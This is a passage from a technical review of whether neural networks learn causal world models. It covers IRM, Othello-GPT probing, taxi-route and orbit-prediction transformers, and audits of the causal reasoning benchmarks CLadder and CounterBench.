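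"Contain" also has a weak meaning here. The babysitting robot could store a table of switching points and look up its answer each night. The robot would then meet the conditions of the first theorem, and an observer could reconstruct the causal model from its choices, but it would not need internal variables for the dog and the baby.

The original theorems also assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt reply that knowing the shift makes the task easier, so an agent that succeeds without this information must know at least as much. That is correct, but success is also much harder without the information. A babysitting robot that observed nothing and did not know whether someone had silenced the dog could not have low regret in both cases. It would have to infer the change from experience. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that see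 only their own history, and locates the necessary knowledge in their memory, since nothing in their input identifies the environment.

Even a good record of the results may not identify which shift occurred. If a fair coin starts to land heads 75% of the time, someone may be turning half of the tails into heads, or turning all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) gives this example and shows how an agent can plan while it tracks the probabilities of both the current state and the possible shifts. But the agent starts with a causal model, so the paper does not show that agents learn one.

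The restriction to decisions that leave the environment alone is unnecessary. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that agents must also learn the causal model when their actions affect the variables that matter to them. In one example, a system controls a lawn sprinkler. It receives the month as input, which affects the chance of rain, and it gains points for wet grass and loses points for using water.

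Their workshop version lists what the observer must know in advance for this extraction to work, including the variables next to the decision in the graph, the arrows between them, and the probabilities of the decision's direct effects. The observer therefore recovers the rest of the environment, but not the immediate effects of the agent's actions. If several agents share an environment, the observer may need only one robust agent to recover the causal model, and can then use that model to calculate the best policies for the others.

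The assumption about the range of shifts is the hardest to meet in practice. The first two theorems require good decisions under every mixture of local interventions on every variable. Real systems face only some of these, and they also face changes that are not interventions on existing variables, such as new variables or a change in which cases enter the data. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts have less complete causal knowledge.

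The babysitting example supports this. Suppose the robot only faces a dog that someone has silenced or made to bark, without any mixtures of the two. If the dog wakes the baby, the robot must leave the bottle cold when the dog is silenced and warm it when the dog is made to bark. If the baby sets off the dog, the robot should warm the bottle in both cases. The robot's two choices therefore reveal the direction of the arrow. But for the probabilities, they show only that the baby's chance of being awake is below one half when the dog is quiet and above one half when it barks.

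### Training on several environments

Developers can try to get some of this robustness by training on data from several environments. A shortcut may be less reliable in one hospital than in another, while the relation between a disease and its direct causes stays the same. According to the compression account of shortcuts, this variation helps if it causes a shortcut to need more corrections than a robust rule.

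Pooling the data loses some of this information because it hides which environment each example came from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). A network turns each input into features, and a final classifier turns those features into a prediction. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) searches for features that give low total error and for which the same final classifier is best in every environment.

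That condition is difficult to enforce directly, so the practical version adds a penalty to the usual loss. The penalty uses a number w, normally 1, that multiplies all of the network's output scores. If a slightly larger or smaller w would lower the error in one environment, the classifier is not the best one for that environment. The penalty is the squared slope of the error with respect to w at w = 1, summed over environments and multiplied by a constant λ.

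Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on a version of Coloured MNIST in which the task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a model that recognises every digit by its shape can predict only 75% of the labels. The colour agreed with the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

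A classifier that uses only colour, trained on equal amounts of data from both environments, gives its preferred label a probability of 0.85. This is too confident for the first environment and not confident enough for the second. The slopes of the cross-entropy loss are about +0.087 and −0.087, which cancel in the pooled data, so ordinary training does not correct either error. The penalty adds the squares of the slopes, which gives 0.015.

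A classifier that uses only shape predicts with a probability of 0.75, which is the right probability in both environments, so its penalty is zero. Its total loss over the two environments is 0.28 higher. With only these two candidates, IRM would select the shape classifier once λ exceeded about 18.

In the experiment, ordinary training reached about 17% accuracy in the test environment, and IRM reached about 67%. The best possible classifier that ignores colour would reach 75%.

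IRM is much less reliable with more than one shortcut. Suppose there are two training environments and two shortcuts that err independently given the label. The first shortcut agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other, and the second agrees in 90% and 80%. A classifier could count how many shortcuts favour each label. In both environments, the shortcuts are both right in 72% of cases, both wrong in 2%, and in disagreement in 26%. The count passes the IRM test because its relation to the label is the same in both environments. If the classifier guesses at random when the shortcuts disagree, it is right 85% of the time, so IRM selects it over a core feature that is right 75% of the time. The classifier would fail if both shortcuts became unreliable.

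Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, in a linear model, IRM can fail to find the invariant solution unless there are more training environments than dimensions of spurious features. Images can have a great many such dimensions. For nonlinear networks, they construct a classifier that nearly satisfies the penalty but behaves like an ordinary one on data far from the training environments. It uses the core features where the training data lie and the shortcuts almost everywhere else, so the penalty stays low because it is measured only on training data.

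Tests on more realistic data were also disappointing. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of IRM, compared methods for generalising to new environments on seven image data sets, with the same network and the same tuning effort for each method. No method beat ordinary training on the pooled data by more than about one percentage point on average.

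One reason is that developers must choose settings such as λ without seeing the test environment. As with the penalty in linear regression, tuning on held-out data from the training environments favours models that use the shortcut. On Coloured MNIST, IRM had a clear advantage only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using data from the test environment.

The benchmarks may be another reason. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) points out that on most popular benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the new ones. This should not happen if the new environments reversed a shortcut that the models relied on, as the test in Coloured MNIST does. Such benchmarks cannot show whether removing shortcuts helps. On this view, the success of ordinary training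 is weak evidence about whether it learns causes.

Recent work on world models suggests that varied data can matter more than a built-in causal graph. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models that receive the correct causal graph with models that do not. When both trained on matched data and could observe everything, they had similar errors outside the training distribution. The graph helped when the layout changed and when part of the environment was hidden, in which case it limited how far errors spread. Learning a robust causal representation was practically intractable when low-level sensor readings were correlated and interventions were limited.

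## Whether sequence predictors recover the mechanism behind their data

The theorems on agents and world models describe systems that succeed under many changes. Many networks are trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next move in a game. Such a network might learn the process that produced the sequence, or only patterns in the sequence. Researchers study this mostly in small artificial worlds, where they know the true process and can compare it with what the network learned.

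Some tests examine the network's internal activity. A researcher trains a probe, a small separate model, to read a quantity such as a map position from that activity. The researcher can then edit the activity and check whether the network's predictions change accordingly. Other tests use only the network's behaviour and check whether all of its answers could come from one consistent system.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

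In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square grid. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, which flips the trapped discs to the player's colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. Each move was written as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and the network received no information about the board, the colours or the rules.

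After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe applied to an untrained network. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums, misclassified at least 20%.

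To find out whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output for a chosen square changed, for example from a white disc to a black one. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones as errors. With the edit, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised the right moves for those boards, because they never occurred in training.

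These edits changed several layers at once. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), the network builds and uses its representation of the board over many layers, so controlling that representation can involve more layers than reading it.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT labels discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player to move, not as black or white. Because the players alternate, a disc's colour is the exclusive or of this label and whether the move number is odd or even, which no weighted sum of the two can compute. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for black and white. Adding a fixed vector to the network's activity could then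 flip a disc in its representation of the board. A probe can therefore fail because the researcher looked for the wrong variables.

High probe accuracy can also mislead. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing each probe's score with a floor, the score achievable from simple inputs, and a ceiling, the score achievable from the full input. In Othello the ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board. Guessing the most common state of each square at each stage of the game is right 61.8% of the time. With this as the floor, the black-and-white probe scores only 35% of the way to the ceiling, while the "mine" and "yours" probe scores 99% of the way. A floor that used more information about the moves would be higher, which would lower both percentages.

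The network probably doesn't rely only on the board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Edits to the board representation still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to combine the board with simpler rules.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found similar board representations in seven language models trained on Othello. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on two versions of the rules at once and used a probe trained on one version to edit the networks' board representations for the other.

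The editing experiments meet part of the introduction's standard for causal structure in a network's weights. Editing the network's representation of the board changes its predicted moves in the same way that changing the real board would change the legal moves.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A high share of legal predictions can be weak evidence that a model has recovered the mechanism behind its data. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time without tracking the board.

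They propose two stricter measures that compare whole continuations instead of single moves. Compression measures whether a network accepts the same continuations after two different sequences that lead to the same state. Distinction measures whether it separates sequences that lead to different states. Some continuations are legal from one state but not the other, and distinction recall is the share of the shortest of these that the network also treats differently.

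Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to transformers trained on taxi rides through Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each ride lists its origin, its destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "southeast". In one data set the rides follow shortest paths, in another they follow shortest paths with randomly altered street lengths, and in a third they follow random routes.

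All three networks almost always predicted a legal next turn. The network trained on shortest paths also found the true shortest path for 97% of new origin-destination pairs. The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of each network's turns with other legal ones.

| Training rides | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid rides, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
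|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The detours in the table are random. When Vafa and colleagues instead replaced 75% of turns with the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability, the random-walk network completed 51% of rides.

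They also drew the map implied by each network's routes. Even the random-walk network's map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over others. Random errors alone do not explain this, because adding them at the same rate to correct routes produced a map much closer to the real one.

Random walks cover unusual routes that efficient drivers avoid, which probably explains their advantage. The random-walk data set was also the largest, with 91 million rides, but the network trained on altered shortest paths was the same size and failed despite having 31 million rides. Similarly, in Othello, the network trained on random games did well on the same measures, while one trained on championship games did poorly and failed as soon as detours began. The championship network had far fewer games, so variety may not be the only reason for the difference.

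### A correct map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's internal activity and reached a different conclusion about its map. They could identify the current intersection from this activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Probes could also predict which intersection a given turn would lead to, with 89% accuracy at intersections they had not trained on.

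In a "teleportation" test, researchers subtracted the vector for the taxi's current intersection and added the vector for another intersection next to the destination. The network usually chose the turn that leads to the destination from the new intersection. It did so in more than half of the trials for 94% of the intersections they could test, so the network uses its map.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to localisation errors, in which the network misidentifies the taxi's current intersection. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's activity, so the vectors that represent them overlap. The signal for the current intersection weakens late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, a situation that is rare in training. Another intersection's signal can then dominate, and the network outputs a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's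 real position. Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors.

A network can fail the compression test without confusing places. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The network represented the right intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test.

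Strengthening the signal for the true position raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Success under heavy adversarial detours rose only from 63% to 72%, so most of the detour failures remained.

The original negative verdict holds up much better for the two networks trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in one and 17% in the other. Both networks had learned the general direction of the destination but little of the map.

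The architecture and training objective matter as well as the data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers helped substantially on the taxi task, while widening them hardly helped. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), training a network to predict several turns ahead improved compression on the shortest-path data.

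### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits with a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses predict where an undisturbed planet will be, while Newton's law also applies to disturbed planets, falling objects and rockets.

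Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They introduced the inductive-bias probe, which measures a trained network's tendency to generalise from examples in some ways rather than others. The probe briefly trains the network on many small new tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the system. If the network has organised its knowledge around that state, it should make similar predictions for sequences that lead to the same state, and often different predictions for sequences that lead to different states.

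They also ran this test on Othello, with tasks that assigned a random 0 or 1 to each board. A transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for separating different ones, where 1 is perfect. The same architecture without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. When they trained another type of network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

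This does not contradict the editing experiments. A network can use a board to predict moves but not rely on the board when learning something else from 100 examples. The networks in this test were also less accurate than Othello-GPT, with about 90% of their top moves legal.

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences, totalling 20 billion tokens, from solar systems with up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and gave every bin its own token. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance.

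The inductive-bias probe nevertheless showed little sign of Newton's law. When the network was trained on new quantities that depended on masses, relative positions and velocities, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict the force on planets in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

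In a further test, they trained the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of systems and got a different wrong formula each time. In one sample the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve distance. For a comparison model that received the true state, the search found Newton's law in every sample.

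The five results show that no single simple law described the network's predictions, but not that the network contains five laws, because the search has to return some formula. Another complication is that a planet's own mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the mass is almost impossible to infer from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by revealing the force at two points of every test orbit. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies closer in mass, and again got a wrong law.

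### Tokens, noise and memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of this failure and identified three problems.

The first was the division of space into tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random vector, so at first the network has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the trained network of Vafa and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that the best linear fit from these vectors to true position had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. This fit mapped a circular orbit to four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a network cannot calculate the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

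In smaller experiments on waves, the error of the map, 1 − R², was roughly proportional to V^1.33 / D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins improves the map but makes predictions coarser.

The large network may still have had an accurate map, because the figure of 0.86 describes only the vectors at its input, and later layers could have combined them into something better. The black-and-white probes in Othello-GPT showed that a linear fit can be poor even when the representation is good.

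Liu and colleagues gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins, which made its predictions unstable. To forecast a whole orbit, a network has to use its own predictions as input, and small errors accumulate until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Vafa and colleagues had found that continuous coordinates worked worse than bins. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to cope with imperfect input. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every data size they tested.

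The network still did not learn Newton's approach, because it had a long context of many past positions. Liu and colleagues varied the context length and used linear probes to look for the components of the force and the parameters of the ellipse.

| Context | Linear fit to force (R²) | Linear fit to ellipse parameters (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

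Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term adds the pull of the sun. In the units of Liu and colleagues, this pull is 1/r² and the time step is 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 is at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier. A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The pull moves it inwards by 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is the correct next position to three decimal places. A network that sees only two positions can therefore predict well by calculating the force from them.

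With a longer context, a network can fit the ellipse instead. Every ellipse with the sun at one focus satisfies r = p − ax − by, where r is the planet's distance from the sun, x and y are its coordinates relative to the sun, and p, a and b are constants for that orbit. Three positions are enough to solve for the three constants, and using more positions reduces the effect of errors. Two positions do not determine the ellipse unless the network also uses the time between them.

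Noise favours fitting an ellipse, because the straight-line calculation doubles any error in the current position and adds the error in the previous one, while a fit to 100 positions averages such errors out. The noise that stabilised the predictions may therefore have made the network more likely to fit ellipses.

### What accurate prediction leaves open

Longer contexts also gave more accurate forecasts, so a developer who chose the context length by prediction error would have ended up with a model that used Kepler's ellipses. Success at control doesn't show that a model has recovered the mechanism either. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* that agents could earn high rewards in simple physical tasks even though their internal forecasts were inaccurate after a few steps.

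In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026), Ziming Liu argues that the ellipse is a legitimate world model because several models can explain the same limited data equally well. People can predict the flight of a ball without knowing Newton's equations.

A model based on the sun's pull and a model that fits an ellipse to past positions make different predictions after an intervention. Suppose a rocket pushes a planet onto a new orbit. The rule for the sun's pull stays the same, so a network that uses it needs only two new positions to predict correctly again. An ellipse fitted to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one. Records of undisturbed orbits contain no such cases, so nothing in them favors the rule for the sun's pull over the ellipse.

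The short-context network has not learned all of Newton's law either. Every orbit in its training data had the same sun, so it could learn how the pull depends on distance but not how it depends on mass. The evidence that it represents force also comes only from probes. To test whether the network uses this representation, researchers could edit the represented force and check whether the planet's predicted path changes to match. Similar edits to Othello-GPT's represented board showed that it uses its board representation.

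Modest design choices can thus determine which mechanism a network represents, but Liu and colleagues already knew the right answer when they made theirs. They tried a context of two because Newton's equation needs only two positions, and they probed for forces because they knew forces explain orbits. They acknowledge that probing requires knowing what to look for. This is a serious limitation for AI systems meant to discover unknown laws. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Keyon Vafa describes the inductive-bias probe as a test bed for problems with known answers, where good results could justify more trust in a model on problems whose answers nobody knows.

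Ziming Liu suggests training on more varied tasks. Ellipses describe the orbit of a single planet but not the motion of chaotic systems, while Newton's laws cover both. Data from both kinds of system could rule out ellipses without requiring the developer to know Newton's laws in advance.

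## Causal reasoning in language models

A language model can answer a causal question by recalling what people have written about it or by inferring the answer from evidence in the question. Recall is enough to say whether altitude affects temperature. If the variables are called A and B and the question lists only correlations, the model has to infer the answer. Anyone who uses a language model on a new scientific problem depends on inference, because nobody has written down the answer yet.

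### Recalling causes

Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues tested recall in 2023 with the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, pairs of real-world variables that Tamim later used to test training speed. They gave language models the names of the two variables instead of the data. GPT-4 named the right cause in about 97% of the pairs, far more than the algorithms that worked from the data. GPT models also did well on short counterfactual questions, but those questions typically state a single premise and ask what would have happened without it, according to *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026).

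Zhao and colleagues also describe several studies in which GPT models systematically reported causal relations between events that had none. One possible explanation is that writers mark causes with words such as "therefore" but rarely mention that two events are unrelated.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues, also in 2023, called language models "causal parrots". They argued that the models reproduce correlations between causal statements in their training text and do not perform causal inference. This is compatible with the 97%, since a model can repeat correct answers it saw in training. For a well-studied pair of variables, a recited answer is as useful as an inferred one. The disagreement matters for relations that nobody has described, and tests with familiar variable names cannot settle it.

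Pietsch (2026) argues in *Words as Difference Makers* that training on text is a form of causal induction. The argument uses the method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every relevant respect but one. If the outcome differs, that respect affects the outcome. Someone in an unfamiliar room uses this method when flipping one light switch at a time to see which light it controls.

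Pietsch applies the method to sentences whose last word a model has to predict. "The English word 'dog' translates to the German" continues with "Hund". Replacing "German" with "French" changes the answer to "chien", and replacing "dog" with "cat" changes it to "Katze", but replacing "word" with "token" changes nothing. A model that gets any of these relations wrong has a higher training loss. Gradient descent on sufficiently varied text should therefore teach a model which words affect the answer. Pietsch accepts that training can get stuck in a poor solution and that the text may not vary enough to distinguish between two candidate causes.

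However, a word that makes a difference to the next word need not name a cause. Suppose a model trains on the hospital records from the drug example in the introduction, written as sentences. Changing "took the drug" to "did not take the drug" lowers the probability of "survived" from 74% to 32%, although giving everyone the drug would reduce survival. The method of difference fails here because the patients also differ in resistance to the disease. Pietsch requires all other relevant circumstances to stay the same, and argues that a long enough passage of text usually contains the ones that matter. That may be enough for predicting words, but records that leave out a confounder do not meet his requirement for learning a drug's effect.

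Pietsch also gives an example in which rain always wets the street and raincoats accompany wet streets 95% of the time. A model that relied on raincoats would make mistakes, so training should teach it to ignore raincoats. This is not guaranteed, because a network can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions, as Puli and colleagues show in their work on max-margin bias.

### Corr2Cause

Jin, Liu and colleagues released Corr2Cause in 2023 to test inference without recall. The dataset contains more than 200,000 artificial examples, according to *Causals* (2026). Each question lists which variables correlate and which are independent, then states a hypothesis about their causal graph. The variables are named with letters and have no hidden common causes. The right answer is "yes" only if the hypothesis holds in every graph that fits the list.

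In one question, all pairs of the variables A, B, C and D correlate, but B and D are independent given A, and so are C and D. The hypothesis is that A and B have a common effect. The independences rule out direct links between B and D and between C and D, leaving A–B, A–C, A–D and B–C. One graph that fits these conditions has the arrows D → A, A → B, A → C and B → C, which make C a common effect of A and B. Reversing B → C gives another graph that fits, but in which A and B have no common effect. The hypothesis might be true, but it does not follow from the conditions, so the answer is "no".

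The 17 language models in the original study performed close to chance. GPT-4 had an accuracy of 64.6% and an F1 score of 29.1 out of 100. The F1 score combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true hypotheses that the model finds. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the benchmark's own examples reached an F1 score of 92.0. But such fine-tuned models did much worse when the researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the questions, so they relied partly on the wording.

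Results for newer models depend on how researchers question them. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, report F1 scores of 34.2 for GLM-5.1 and 32.8 for Qwen3-30B, both with reasoning enabled. They also cite a 2025 study in which the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did well without fine-tuning.

*Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) gives an example of how long reasoning can fail. Asked whether two of five variables had a common effect, a model wrote 47,000 characters and wrongly answered no. It knew what a collider was, but on the path B → E ← A – D it treated A as the collider, although its own arrows pointed to E. It then ruled out the link between A and D. As the title indicates, models make better deductions with a written summary of what all the equivalent graphs have in common.

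### CLadder

CLadder, which Jin, Chen and colleagues published the same year, tests the opposite step. Each question gives the model a causal graph and some probabilities, and the model has to work out an effect. A program generates the questions from templates. They cover ten question types and all three rungs of Pearl's ladder, and every answer is yes or no.

A question of this kind about the drug example would state that resistance affects blood pressure and survival, blood pressure affects who takes the drug, and the drug affects survival. It would then give the share of patients with high blood pressure (23.75%) and the survival rates below, and ask whether taking the drug increases the chance of survival.

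| | Survival without the drug | Survival with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure | 30.7% | 1.6% |
| High blood pressure | 70% | 100% |

The graph justifies weighting the two rows by their share of patients, as the health minister did earlier. This gives 40% survival without the drug and 25% with it, so the answer is no.

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) reports that GPT-4 answered 64% of CLadder questions correctly in 2023. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested models released since then on 9,866 new questions, made with the program that generated CLadder. GPT-5.2 answered 76.3% correctly without reasoning and 91.7% with a medium amount of reasoning. GPT-5.5 rose from 81.4% to 94.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 84.4% to 93.5%.

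### The audit of CLadder

Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores measure causal reasoning, because CLadder's templates create shortcuts. Many questions about average effects can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. In the drug example, this rule is right if the row for normal blood pressure comes first and wrong if the row for high blood pressure does. The rule is almost always right on CLadder's own questions. One likely reason is that the program usually fixes in advance whether each cause in a story raises or lowers its effect, so the effect rarely changes direction between rows.

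Other question types have even simpler shortcuts. For questions about collider bias, the program ignores the numbers, because the answer to "Does X affect Y?" is always no and the answer to "Does X not affect Y?" is always yes.

To test how well such patterns predict the answers, the researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Its inputs included the length of the question, a few of the probabilities, and the presence of words such as "increase" and "overall". It answered 87% of questions correctly without access to the causal graph.

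Language models can learn from the templates too. Before training on CLadder questions, four open models scored between 52% and 64%. All four exceeded 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000, and the smallest improved about as fast as the largest. Copies of CLadder are widespread online, so newer commercial models have probably trained on some of its questions.

Clarke and colleagues then deleted information that a causal calculation needs. Removing the background conditions, the causal graph or both lowered the scores of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing probabilities lowered scores more, but the models were still 11 to 21 points above chance on questions that no longer contained enough information for a calculation.

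In another test, the researchers deleted one token at a time from the questions. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but deleting "hard" from "hard-working" made it wrong almost every time. On a nearly identical question with other variable names, it was right in 8% of runs. The researchers appear to have turned the model's reasoning off for this test. GPT-5.2 answers 74.9% of questions of this type correctly without reasoning and 99.1% with it, so this brittleness may not occur with reasoning.

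Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely exploit superficial patterns learned from CLadder data, but their results for individual question types fit this conclusion poorly.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 56.9% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
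| Backdoor adjustment | 62.2% | 82.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

A model that had learned CLadder's shortcuts should do best on collider bias questions, where the wording alone determines the answer, but GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on them. Both models answered more than 90% of deterministic counterfactuals correctly, while the random forest performed at chance on them. The large gain from reasoning is easier to explain if the language models calculate at least some of the answers, though they could have learned subtler patterns than the forest did.

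The deletion tests are also limited evidence, because they don't show that models guess when they have the information to calculate the answer. Someone without the graph who reads that 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients recover will sensibly guess that the treatment helps. CLadder's confounders rarely reverse the direction of an effect, so that guess will usually be right, and the tests show only that the answers are easy to guess.

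The audit shows that a high overall score on CLadder is weak evidence of causal reasoning. As Clarke and colleagues recommend, researchers should compare language models with a simple model trained on the same data. They should also do this for each question type, because an average of 87% hides a type on which the simple model fails completely.

### CounterBench

If the models had learned to reason about causes, their skill should carry over to other tests. Clarke and colleagues tested this with CounterBench, an independent set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. On 1,200 of its questions, all the commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, indistinguishable from guessing.

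The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so CounterBench must contain surface cues similar to CLadder's. These cues make it a poor test of causal reasoning. They also undermine the explanation that the commercial models rely on CLadder's shortcuts. If the models did, some of those shortcuts should have worked on CounterBench, as they did for the forest and for the four open models fine-tuned on CLadder, which scored between 59% and 72%. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the commercial models do not seem to use the same transferable features.

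The commercial models received a "one-word prompt". If this means they had to answer in one word, a model without reasoning could not write out intermediate steps. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could reason before answering but still scored only 50.3% and 52.1%, so the prompt is at most part of the explanation for the low scores.

It is also strange that GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally badly on CounterBench, because they scored 52% and 93% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, where the forest's cues were useless. The skill may not carry over to CounterBench's phrasing, or the models may interpret its questions differently from its answer key. Reading the reasoning behind some of the "wrong" answers would help distinguish these explanations. Until someone does, the CounterBench result is not good evidence that language models cannot reason about counterfactuals.

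### A claimed impossibility proof

Roy and Parbhoo make the stronger claim that language models cannot reliably infer causal graphs from correlations, regardless of model size or the amount of training data. Their "kernel obstruction theorem" is supposed to prove this even for models that are fine-tuned, trained on pairs of better and worse answers, or given examples in the prompt.

It treats a model as a weighted sum of fixed features. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are in terms of those features. If two candidate answers have a similarity of at least 1 − δ, where 1 means identical, their scores can differ by at most

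B × κ × √(2δ),

where B limits the size of the weights and κ the size of the features. With B = κ = 1, a δ of 0.02 allows a difference of 0.2, and a δ of 0.0002 allows only 0.02. Roy and Parbhoo argue that questions about larger graphs have longer texts but still differ in only a few words, so δ shrinks towards zero as graphs grow.

The inequality is correct but does not support the conclusion. It applies only if training barely changes the model's features, which theorists call the lazy regime. Networks often leave this regime. The transformer that Nichani and colleagues trained, for example, learned a causal graph by moving its attention from all earlier positions to the right ones. A model also chooses correctly whenever the right answer scores even slightly higher, so a small difference in scores does not make the answer wrong.

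Fine-tuned models also answer many long yes-or-no questions well, including those in the original Corr2Cause, which is evidence against the argument. The argument would apply to all such questions, whether they concern causes, arithmetic or law, because the text with "yes" is always almost identical to the text with "no".

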